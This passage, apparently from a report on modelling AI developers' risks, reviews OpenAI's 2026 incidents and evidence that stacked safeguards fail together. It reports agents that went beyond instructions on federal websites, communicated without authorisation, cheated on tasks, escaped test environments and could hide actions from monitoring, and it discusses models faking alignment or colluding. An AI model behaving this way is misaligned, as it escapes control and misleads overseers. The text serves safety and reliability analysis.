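| That incident | Second training pause (until 1 October) | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Disclosure of incidents on government websites (25 September) | Second training pause | Probably not, although early reports put them hours apart |
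| Second training pause | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Unknown, the reported reason is poor results in internal tests |
| Attack on Hugging Face | California sues OpenAI (November) | In part, the attack is one of 80 incidents that the state counts |

The training that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI gives the attack and the evidence about Astra as separate reasons for slowing down. Astra played no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The attack caused some of the delay, since OpenAI lists delays to frontier training as part of its response, but nobody outside the company can tell how many weeks the attack added.

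Senator Josh Hawley opened the Senate inquiry specifically over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several AI developers and became public at the end of September. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The attack may have influenced the FTC inquiry's later course, but could hardly have started it unless the agency knew about the breach before the public did.

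News reports differ on what led to the second pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) puts the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times account fits the dates better. By OpenAI's count, the pause had lasted 11 days when training resumed on 1 October, so it began around 20 September. Probably only the announcement of the pause, or its extension to more work, followed the disclosure on 25 September.

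The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra may not be part of the chain, though it looks like the last step. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. That could have stopped the release even without the pause. The July agents also went beyond their assigned tasks, so a common cause in how OpenAI trains its models seems more likely than a direct link from the pause to the cancellation. This affects the choice of remedy, because better training might both prevent another escape and make GPT-6.1 stay within its authority, whereas stricter network controls could only prevent an escape.

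Most incidents do not start a chain like this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 that showed a "loss of control", and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the company is publicly known to have halted training only twice. Two pauses in 80 incidents gives an average chance of 2.5%, which is far too low for an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, where a pause was close to certain. A simulation should therefore draw an incident's severity first, then apply the chance of a pause at that severity. Otherwise it will produce too many pauses after minor incidents and too few after severe ones.

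### Could delay cause more incidents?

The 2026 sequence suggests a feedback loop in which a delay puts a developer under pressure to shorten testing, shorter testing leads to more incidents, and incidents lead to more delay. The link from incidents to delay is well documented at OpenAI. The link from delay to shorter testing is a hypothesis, but a plausible one, because a developer still pays for computing power while it waits and rivals continue to release models.

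The most direct support comes from Bonta, who accuses OpenAI in a lawsuit of an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This allegation is about haste in general, whereas the loop requires that delays make the haste worse. OpenAI may also have acted hastily in July. It opened an internal security investigation on 5 July and had restarted its hacking tests by 8 July, before it understood that agents had been communicating and reaching the internet. These dates are consistent with haste, but also with OpenAI's explanation that its teams communicated poorly. One team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant it was.

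OpenAI's own list of causes does not include schedule pressure. The listed causes are cheating on tasks, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, agents adopting each other's goals, missing safeguards and slow escalation. The omission is only weak evidence against the loop, since few companies would volunteer that they had hurried. OpenAI's behaviour after the attack is better evidence against it. The company lost time in August, but then expanded monitoring and required stronger proof of alignment before continuing its largest training run. After the September incident it spent more time on testing, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when the results were poor. However, inquiries and press attention may have kept the company from cutting tests short, so its behaviour does not show what would happen without them.

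The strength of the loop depends on the product of two effects. Suppose a programme would have N₀ incidents over some long period without any feedback. Each incident causes a delays on average, and each delay adds b later incidents. The expected number of incidents N then satisfies

N = N₀ + a × b × N

and so, if a × b is below 1,

N = N₀ / (1 − a × b)

With N₀ = 10, a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the loop raises the expected number of incidents from 10 to 11.8. If b is 2, it rises to 25. But if each delay prevents half an incident (b = −0.5), the number falls to 8.7. The events of 2026 provide some evidence about a, at least for severe incidents, but they do not show whether b is positive or negative. A record of planned and actual testing time for each model would help most, because it would show whether testing shrinks when a project falls behind. Until a developer has such a record, it makes sense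 to run a time-stepped simulation with several values of b, including negative ones.

### Links that lower the total

OpenAI's second pause is the best evidence for a negative b. During those 11 days the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outsiders also benefited, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions.

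OpenAI also used lessons from the July attack to strengthen Astra's controls, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to the attack, but the results show that a model can become more capable and harder to misuse at the same time.

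It is less clear that the pauses prevented any incidents. The September incident happened after the first pause and the accompanying security work. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. In October they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen. Two months without a worse incident could reflect better safeguards or luck.

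A pause may reduce one developer's risk more than it reduces the public's. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training when a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, citing what would happen if one developer paused while others continued. If customers and researchers moved to a less careful rival, the public's total risk could rise. Nobody has measured this effect, and OpenAI's pauses were probably too short to reveal it.

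Delays can also overlap, which makes the total delay shorter than their sum. In August, OpenAI's concerns about the attack and about Astra were holding up work at the same time. Suppose a register lists two events that would each stop training for three months. If both stop it during the same three months, the release slips by three months, but a simulation that adds the two delays will give six months. Here, a positive correlation in timing reduces the total delay.

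Many pairs of risks are almost unrelated, such as storm damage to a data centre and a model that exceeds its instructions in a test. Their losses can still interact, since a developer that has already paused training loses less when a storm cuts the power. But an analyst can reasonably treat their probabilities as independent and focus on the model, the computing clusters and the evaluators that many projects share.

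## Whether safeguards fail separately

Many serious risks in an AI developer's register have low probabilities only because several safeguards would all have to fail. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack may have to get past an identity check, the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers and a team that monitors usage. An analyst could estimate the chance that such a request succeeds by multiplying the failure probabilities of the four safeguards. That estimate is right only if the safeguards fail independently, and any error carries into the simulated total.

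*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one protection that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail at once, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 10%, and the single protection would have been safer.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten protections, such as a thief having an administrator's password. Otherwise they fail independently, just often enough to keep each one's overall failure rate at 10%. The probability of harm is then about 1 in 100, which is 100 million times what it would be if they always failed independently, and no better than with the single good protection alone.

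| Number of protections | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 1% shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The second safeguard still helps a great deal, but any safeguard after the third adds almost nothing unless it also works when the shared condition holds.

### The beta-factor model

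Reliability engineers have a standard way to calculate this, the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear engineering in the 1970s. It applies to n identical components, each with failure probability Q. A fraction β of each component's failures come from a common cause that makes all of them fail, and the rest are independent. Then

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

When Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.01, the 1 in 100 in the example. Adding protections rapidly shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. With ten protections and the same Q, the joint failure probability is 0.1% if β is 1% and 5% if β is 50%, so it depends almost entirely on β.

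For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate β from maintenance records, and values between 1% and 10% are common. AI developers have published no comparable records for their safeguards. The model is also crude, because it lets a common cause defeat all the components or none, when a real one might defeat three out of five. More detailed versions allow for partial failures, but they have more parameters to estimate.

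An analyst also has to decide how long a common cause of failure lasts. Suppose a developer faces 100 serious misuse attempts in a year, and there is a 1% chance that all the safeguards fail together. If that chance applies separately to each attempt, perhaps because a particular phrasing gets past every filter, one attempt succeeds on average and the P95 is three. If the shared failure is a flaw in the model that lasts all year, there is a 1% chance that all 100 attempts succeed and a 99% chance that none do, so the average is still one but the P95 is zero.

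Safeguards can also fail together without any single event that defeats them all, because some cases are hard for every safeguard. If f(x) and g(x) are the chances that two safeguards miss a case x, and they are independent once the case is known, then

P(both miss) = Mean(f) × Mean(g) + Cov(f, g)

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this formula to AI models that write and check code. The formula builds on work by the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and that each safeguard misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall, but two safeguards both miss 3.25% of requests, compared with 1% if they failed independently. Ten safeguards all miss about 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 10 billion if they failed independently. An attacker who knew which requests were hard to recognise,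 and sent only those, would get past all ten about once in 400 attempts.

### Programs written separately by people and by AI

Software engineers tested the independence assumption decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

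For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program.

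Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. Using versions from two universities didn't help, since every common fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared at both.

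This could happen without the students influencing each other. They found the same parts of the problem difficult, and some made the same mistakes there. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But a shared mistake doesn't always make versions fail together often. Four students wrongly treated comparing the cosines of two angles as equivalent to comparing the angles, but this made several versions fail together in only eight tests.

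The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing what it had done.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the same specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of those tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

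That excess of 3.7 times is smaller than the students' tenfold, but the AI-written programs were more likely to fail on identical sets of tests. Twenty-one of them failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. No two of the students' failing programs even had the same number of failures. Most of the AI programs' failures came from two similar conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several companies' models.

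### Correlated errors between language models

Programs for one task are a narrow test, so measurements across many questions help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared company.

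This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters most for a stack of safeguards. It may also exaggerate how much shared errors increase with accuracy. If the official answer to some questions is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error.

A hiring experiment in the same paper more closely resembles a stack of safeguards. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked at random. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit, so part of this agreement is good judgement rather than shared error, but multiplying the separate rejection rates would still have underestimated the share of applicants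 with no interviews by a factor of about 60.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models with a score that is 0 when the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree completely. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

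They also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against the official answers, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, similarity and score were still correlated after controlling for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. A developer that uses one model to check another should therefore expect the checker to miss some errors because it would have made them itself.

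Evidence from code partly contradicts the trend for more capable models to fail in more similar ways. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Two programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Asking a model to work step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference.

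Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlap more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their average overlap score rises from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Much of this rise is an artefact, because the score grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Converting the averages into correlations gives roughly 0.7 for ordinary tests and a little under 0.8 for edge cases.

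It is therefore unclear whether more capable models make more correlated errors. The studies measure different things, and all of them predate GPT-6 Astra. Even if the correlation grows, joint failures can become rarer. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both are wrong 7.2% of the time. If their successors are each wrong only 5% of the time but the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong 2.6% of the time. The newer pair fails together less often, but assuming independence would understate its joint failure rate by a factor of about ten, compared with just under two for the older pair.

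### Shared failure conditions of alignment techniques

Developers also rely on several techniques to make models pursue the goals that people intend. Measuring whether these fail together is much harder, because the failures that matter most may only appear in models more capable than today's. Dung and Mai instead reasoned through seven techniques:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer.
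- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating, following written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will learn what the supervisor meant rather than copy its mistakes.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
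- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.

Dung and Mai asked which of these safeguards might fail under each of seven conditions. One condition is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. In the table, "fails" means they see a real chance of failure, and a question mark means they consider it unclear.

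| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | – | – | – | ? | – | fails | fails |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | ? | – |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | fails | fails | fails | – | fails | – | – |
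| AI systems collude | – | fails | fails | fails | – | ? | – |
| Emergent misalignment | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | – | – |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | – | – |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | – | fails |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback shares five of them. A developer that combined these three techniques, which are also the easiest to add to current training methods, would get much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition. Dung and Mai consider that pair promising, but nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

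The table is based on reasoning about mechanisms rather than measurement, and doesn't give the probability of any condition or how often a technique fails when the condition holds. Two techniques that share one likely condition could fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones. Techniques can share a weakness that rarely makes them fail together, as four of the students' programs did with the mistake with cosines. Some entries are also uncertain by Dung and Mai's own account. Their text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as prone to neither.

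For a simulation, the table is most useful as a list of possible shared causes. An analyst could make each condition a variable in a Bayesian network and ask experts how likely each technique is to fail when the condition holds and when it doesn't. The conditions may also be linked, since a sudden jump in capabilities could make early deception more likely.

### What imperfect diversity is worth

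Safeguards can be worth combining even if they don't fail independently. When Ron and colleagues combined their AI-written programs in every possible group of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. It would have fallen to about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently, but removing two-thirds of the failures is still a large gain from adding two more AI-written programs. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%.

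These results probably understate what extra safeguards can do, because a three-member majority vote fails when two members fail, while a stack of safeguards fails only when all of them do. Some systems use this by treating any disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed, so it could miss an error only if both programs made the same one.

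Extra layers become dangerous when developers use them to justify weaker layers. Supporters of N-version programming argued that voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and an AI developer could make the same argument about its filters. In the ten-protection example, replacing one protection that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time does not reduce the risk if there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together.

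A developer that wants credit for diversity should therefore measure it for each pair of safeguards. For a model that writes code and another that checks it, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which flaws get past both by the rate expected if the two failed independently. If the checker misses 10% of flaws planted by someone else but 30% of the writer's own, the ratio is 3. Buying the two models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, because the companies train on much of the same public data. The developer also needs to measure the ratio again whenever either model changes.

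Such tests are feasible for two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks. In 1,000 test attacks, both should miss about 10 if they fail independently and about 18 if a shared weakness affects 1% of attacks. But no developer could confirm that ten safeguards would all miss only 1 attack in 10 billion. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such high reliability.

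Even 30 billion tests would provide little evidence about a flaw that affects a whole model. If one model in 100 learns to fake good behaviour well enough to defeat every safeguard, all the tests on a single model amount to one sample from the population of models. To argue that the safeguards would hold, the developer has to show that at least one of them doesn't depend on the model's behaviour or on anything else that could fail with it.

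To keep safeguards from failing together, engineers often build a separate protection system. The ATLAS particle detector at CERN, for example, has a safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the normal control system (Sakharov 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be a network block or a limit on permissions that works whatever the model does. Ghanem argues that such fixed checks don't share a model's blind spots, but they only cover the failures they were designed for. They can also have faults, like the configuration error that gave OpenAI's research model internet access in September 2026.

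Without evidence of this kind, an analyst could assume that the probability of all the safeguards failing is at least, for example, 1 in 1,000, however many there are. The analyst would lower this minimum only if the developer identified a separate protection and showed that it works when the others fail.

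## What a well-specified distribution requires

The minimum of 1 in 1,000 is an allowance for whatever the analyst has overlooked about the safeguards. Other entries in the register need similar scrutiny, because a simulation takes their distributions as given. An analyst can rely on the simulated total only if those distributions meet four requirements:

- **Outcomes:** the list contains everything that could matter to the decision.
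- **Tail:** the family of distributions gives extreme outcomes roughly the right probability.
- **Calibration:** events with a stated chance of 10% happen about one time in ten, and ranges with a stated confidence of 90% contain the true value about nine times in ten.
- **Stability:** the parameters still hold at the end of the forecast period.

Meeting three of the four requirements may not be enough. Even if the team for NASA's second carbon observatory had given a perfect range for every cost on its list, its total would have been too low because the list left out the launch rocket.

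### Outcomes that nobody listed

A checklist can reveal some gaps. When Joubert and Snyman sorted the 1,063 South African risks into standard categories, process complexity and material impurities had no entries. The projects may have had no such risks, or nobody may have looked for them. The simulation also left out 20 projects because 20 of the company's 106 registers were too incomplete to use. Those projects could well be riskier than average, since a team that hasn't finished its register may be behind on other work too.

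For causes that no checklist reveals, an analyst can add a leak term, a probability that the event happens through some cause outside the model. Suppose that several listed causes can each trigger a security breach independently, and that cause i does so with probability cᵢ during the year. With a leak of L, the chance of a breach is

P(breach) = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

If outside hackers have a 5% chance of causing a breach, insiders 3% and a compromised supplier 2%, the combined chance is 9.7%. Adding a 3% leak term, which covers causes not listed, raises it to 12.4%.

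The developer's own record is the best guide to the size of the leak. If five of its last 20 incidents had causes missing from the register, there was one incident from an unlisted cause for every three from listed causes, which suggests a leak of about a third of 9.7%. The analyst has to use the register as it stood before each incident. Teams usually add a cause after it has led to an incident, so using today's register would undercount the incidents that came from unlisted causes.

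A leak covers missing causes of a listed event. A missing kind of loss needs its own entry, with a probability and a range of costs, both of which will be rough guesses. Leaks can also hide dependence between events. An unlisted cause might produce a breach, a delay and a lawsuit together, but a simulation that draws a separate leak for each will treat them as unrelated. And since a leak has no mechanism, the model can't show which safeguard would reduce it. Before July 2026, a leak could have allowed for OpenAI's agents escaping their tests in some unforeseen way, but it wouldn't have shown that the agents should be stopped from communicating.

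Jackson and colleagues report that experts at a workshop on AI risk models saw many current estimates as lower bounds, because they cover only selected scenarios and nobody has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. A lower bound can still help a developer compare two safeguards, but it can't show that the risk is below a given limit.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear power is the longest-running test of whether careful analysts list enough outcomes. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low.

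*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the study gave only a cursory analysis of the serious 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and that analysts developed detailed fire models only as they learned from that fire. Around 1990, a French study showed that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent when a reactor is shut down or at low power as when it runs at full power. An analysis of full-power operation alone could therefore miss about half the risk.

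But the study also found dangers that most engineers had underrated. It showed that a small pipe break could matter more than the large break plants were designed to withstand, and it drew attention to human error. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved both a small coolant leak and operator mistakes.

Early attempts to check the estimate against experience went badly. Lellouche (1981), of the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the 1975 figure was conservative and couldn't be too low. Parry (1981), in *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, objected that Lellouche's analysis did not support this claim. Parry asked what the absence of any core melt in a light water reactor, the usual American type, could show about the estimate. It could show very little, because even 1,000 reactor-years without a melt would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year,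 which is 60 times the study's figure. In any case, a core had already melted at Three Mile Island, though engineers discovered this only years later, when they could inspect it.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a longer record, with three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count once or separately. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number in 15,000 reactor-years is 0.75, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. The chance of five or more is only about 0.1%, but counting five overstates the evidence against the estimate, because one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors and their failures were not independent.

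Even the count of three accidents is an imperfect test of the 1975 study's estimate, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Without Chernobyl there are two accidents, and the chance of two or more would be about 17% if the estimate were right. The record is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the estimate was too low.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes that nearly all statistical studies of the question conclude that the industry's standard method dramatically underestimates the risk of accidents.

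Siu and colleagues, writing for the American regulator, reply that such studies treat all reactors as interchangeable. Estimated risk varies more than tenfold among American reactors alone, and many plants have become safer because of past accidents and analyses. Estimates from world accident counts also depend heavily on what the analyst includes. One author counted 11 accidents, some of them at early experimental plants, and estimated 8 core-damage events per 10,000 reactor-years. A year later, the same author dropped the doubtful accidents and the estimate fell by half.

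This is a good reason not to apply the world average to a particular plant, but the plant estimates can still be tested. However much the plants differ, the expected number of accidents is the sum of their individual estimates over all the years of operation, and analysts can compare that sum with the actual number. Siu and colleagues also insist that their models don't make predictions. That is true of any single accident, but a set of frequencies still implies roughly how many accidents to expect.

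In the same report, the models' failure rates for individual components generally agree with operating records, as do the estimates for four of the five types of safety system that analysts compared. If the parts are about right and the total is too low, the most likely explanations are accident sequences that the models omit and failures that share a cause. AI developers are in a worse position because they have neither a long record of accidents nor components with known failure rates.

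### Bounded ranges and power laws

Once a risk is on the list, somebody has to choose the shape of its losses. Many registers ask staff for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and turn these into a triangular or a PERT distribution. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the minimum a to the most likely value m and falls in a straight line to the maximum b. A PERT distribution is a smooth curve through the same three points that gives less weight to the extremes. Their means are

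Triangular: (a + m + b) / 3

PERT: (a + 4m + b) / 6

Both assign zero probability to anything above the maximum. This is harmless when a contract or a law of physics sets a real maximum. Usually, though, the maximum is the worst case that somebody imagined, and the simulation treats anything worse as impossible.

A power law has no maximum. Above some starting value x₀, its density is

f(x) = ((α − 1)/x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−α)

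and the chance of exceeding x, for a loss that has passed x₀, is (x/x₀)^(−(α − 1)). The exponent α sets how fast the tail thins, and a lower α means a fatter tail.

Whether the average is finite depends on how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 2.3, a tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it about 20 times rarer. Losses between 10 and 100 times x₀ therefore add half as much to the average as losses between 1 and 10 times x₀. Each further tenfold band adds half as much as the one before, so the average is finite. When α is 2, every band adds the same amount, so the average is infinite, and below 2 each band adds more than the one before. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow faster, so it is finite only when α is above 3.

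With a fat tail, a very large total usually comes from one very large loss. Suppose two independent losses each start at $1 million and follow a power law with α = 2.3. The total could reach $100 million because one loss is at least $99 million or because both are at least $50 million, among other ways. The single huge loss is about 130 times as likely as the pair. Spreading money over more projects gives little protection against a total of this kind. (This is a matter of each risk's own shape, and it can happen without any tail dependence between the two.)

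Fat tails also make several standard tools less reliable. When the variance isn't finite, the formula for the variance of a total fails, and a correlation estimated from a sample may never converge as the sample grows. Halving the error in a simulated mean normally takes four times as many runs, but with α = 2.3 it takes about 20 times as many. Quantiles such as the P95 are much more stable, because the size of the few most extreme draws doesn't affect them.

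#### Cost overruns in IT projects

The best evidence on the shape of overruns in software work comes from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). They collected records of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and could compare actual and estimated costs for 4,677 of them. About half of the projects came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest came from 29 of the 367 firms they approached.

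The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and cost underruns were about as common as overruns. But the mean ratio was 1.8, and the highest was 280, for a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost about $425,000. Of the 4,677 projects, 495 (10.6%) cost more than twice their estimates. Above that point, the ratios fitted a power law with α = 2.3, which has a finite mean but infinite variance.

The next table applies this to a project with a $100 million budget. The triangular and PERT columns assume that staff estimated a minimum cost of $50 million, a most likely cost of $100 million and a maximum of $250 million. The last column extends the fitted power law to a project of this size.

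| Chance that the final cost exceeds | Triangular | PERT | Power law from IT projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 8.3% | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| $250 million | 0% | 0% | 7.9% |
| $500 million | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| $1 billion | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| $10 billion | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |

The triangular distribution gives nearly the right chance of doubling, but it assigns no probability to the expensive cases above its upper limit. The last row is hard to believe, since most organisations would cancel a $100 million project long before it cost $10 billion. The data can't show how often that happens because they exclude cancelled projects. Cancelled projects still lose money, so excluding them may also make the record look better than it was.

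Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and state that the average overrun "does not exist", which their evidence doesn't establish. They found exponents below 2 only when they started the tail somewhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the budget, where few projects remain. An infinite mean would require the exponent to stay below 2 however far out the tail goes. Still, their main estimate has an uncertainty of about 0.2, so an exponent of 2 isn't far outside the plausible range.

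They suggest that these tails arise because trouble in one part of a system spreads to the parts connected to it. To test this, they simulated projects with 300 components, one of which affected 75 others. The resulting overruns also fitted a power law, with α = 2.5. The mechanism is plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. The match is loose, since the simulated power law began only at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data, and they had allowed a single component to overrun by up to 280 times its cost.

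An AI developer shouldn't simply copy the exponent of 2.3, because much of its spending goes on computing contracts with stated prices, and a training run differs from a payroll system. Delays may also have thinner tails than costs. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the exponent was 3.3, which gives a finite variance. The study is still a good reason to test any bounded range against a fatter-tailed alternative, and to assume that a later project will probably exceed the worst overrun on record. With α = 2.3, the largest overrun on record will typically be about six times as big if the record covers ten times as many projects.

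Where losses have a real limit, such as all the money the company could raise, the analyst should cap them there and state the cap. For the fattest tails, the choice of cap can determine the result. If α is 1.8, capping each loss at 100 times x₀ gives a mean of 8.6 times x₀, while a cap of 1,000 times x₀ gives 15.9 times x₀.

### Calibrating the numbers

Most of the numbers in a register come from people, who tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, business students gave ranges they believed were 98% likely to contain the true value, but about four in ten of the true values fell outside them.

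An error like that also distorts the total. Suppose a developer's staff give 90% ranges for a set of independent, normally distributed costs, but only half of the actual costs fall inside them. The true standard deviation of each cost, and therefore of the total, is then 2.4 times the figure in the model.

Checking averages may not reveal this. The budgets of the IT projects were usually "most likely" estimates with at most 15% added for contingency. They were very accurate at the median, but about one project in nine cost more than twice its estimate, so the planners had allowed far too little for bad outcomes.

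Experts can also be too pessimistic. According to Siu and colleagues, early reactor studies used expert judgement to estimate how often events that can start an accident occur, and later statistics showed lower frequencies. An analyst who widened every range and raised every probability would have made those estimates worse. It is better to measure each group's errors and correct for them.

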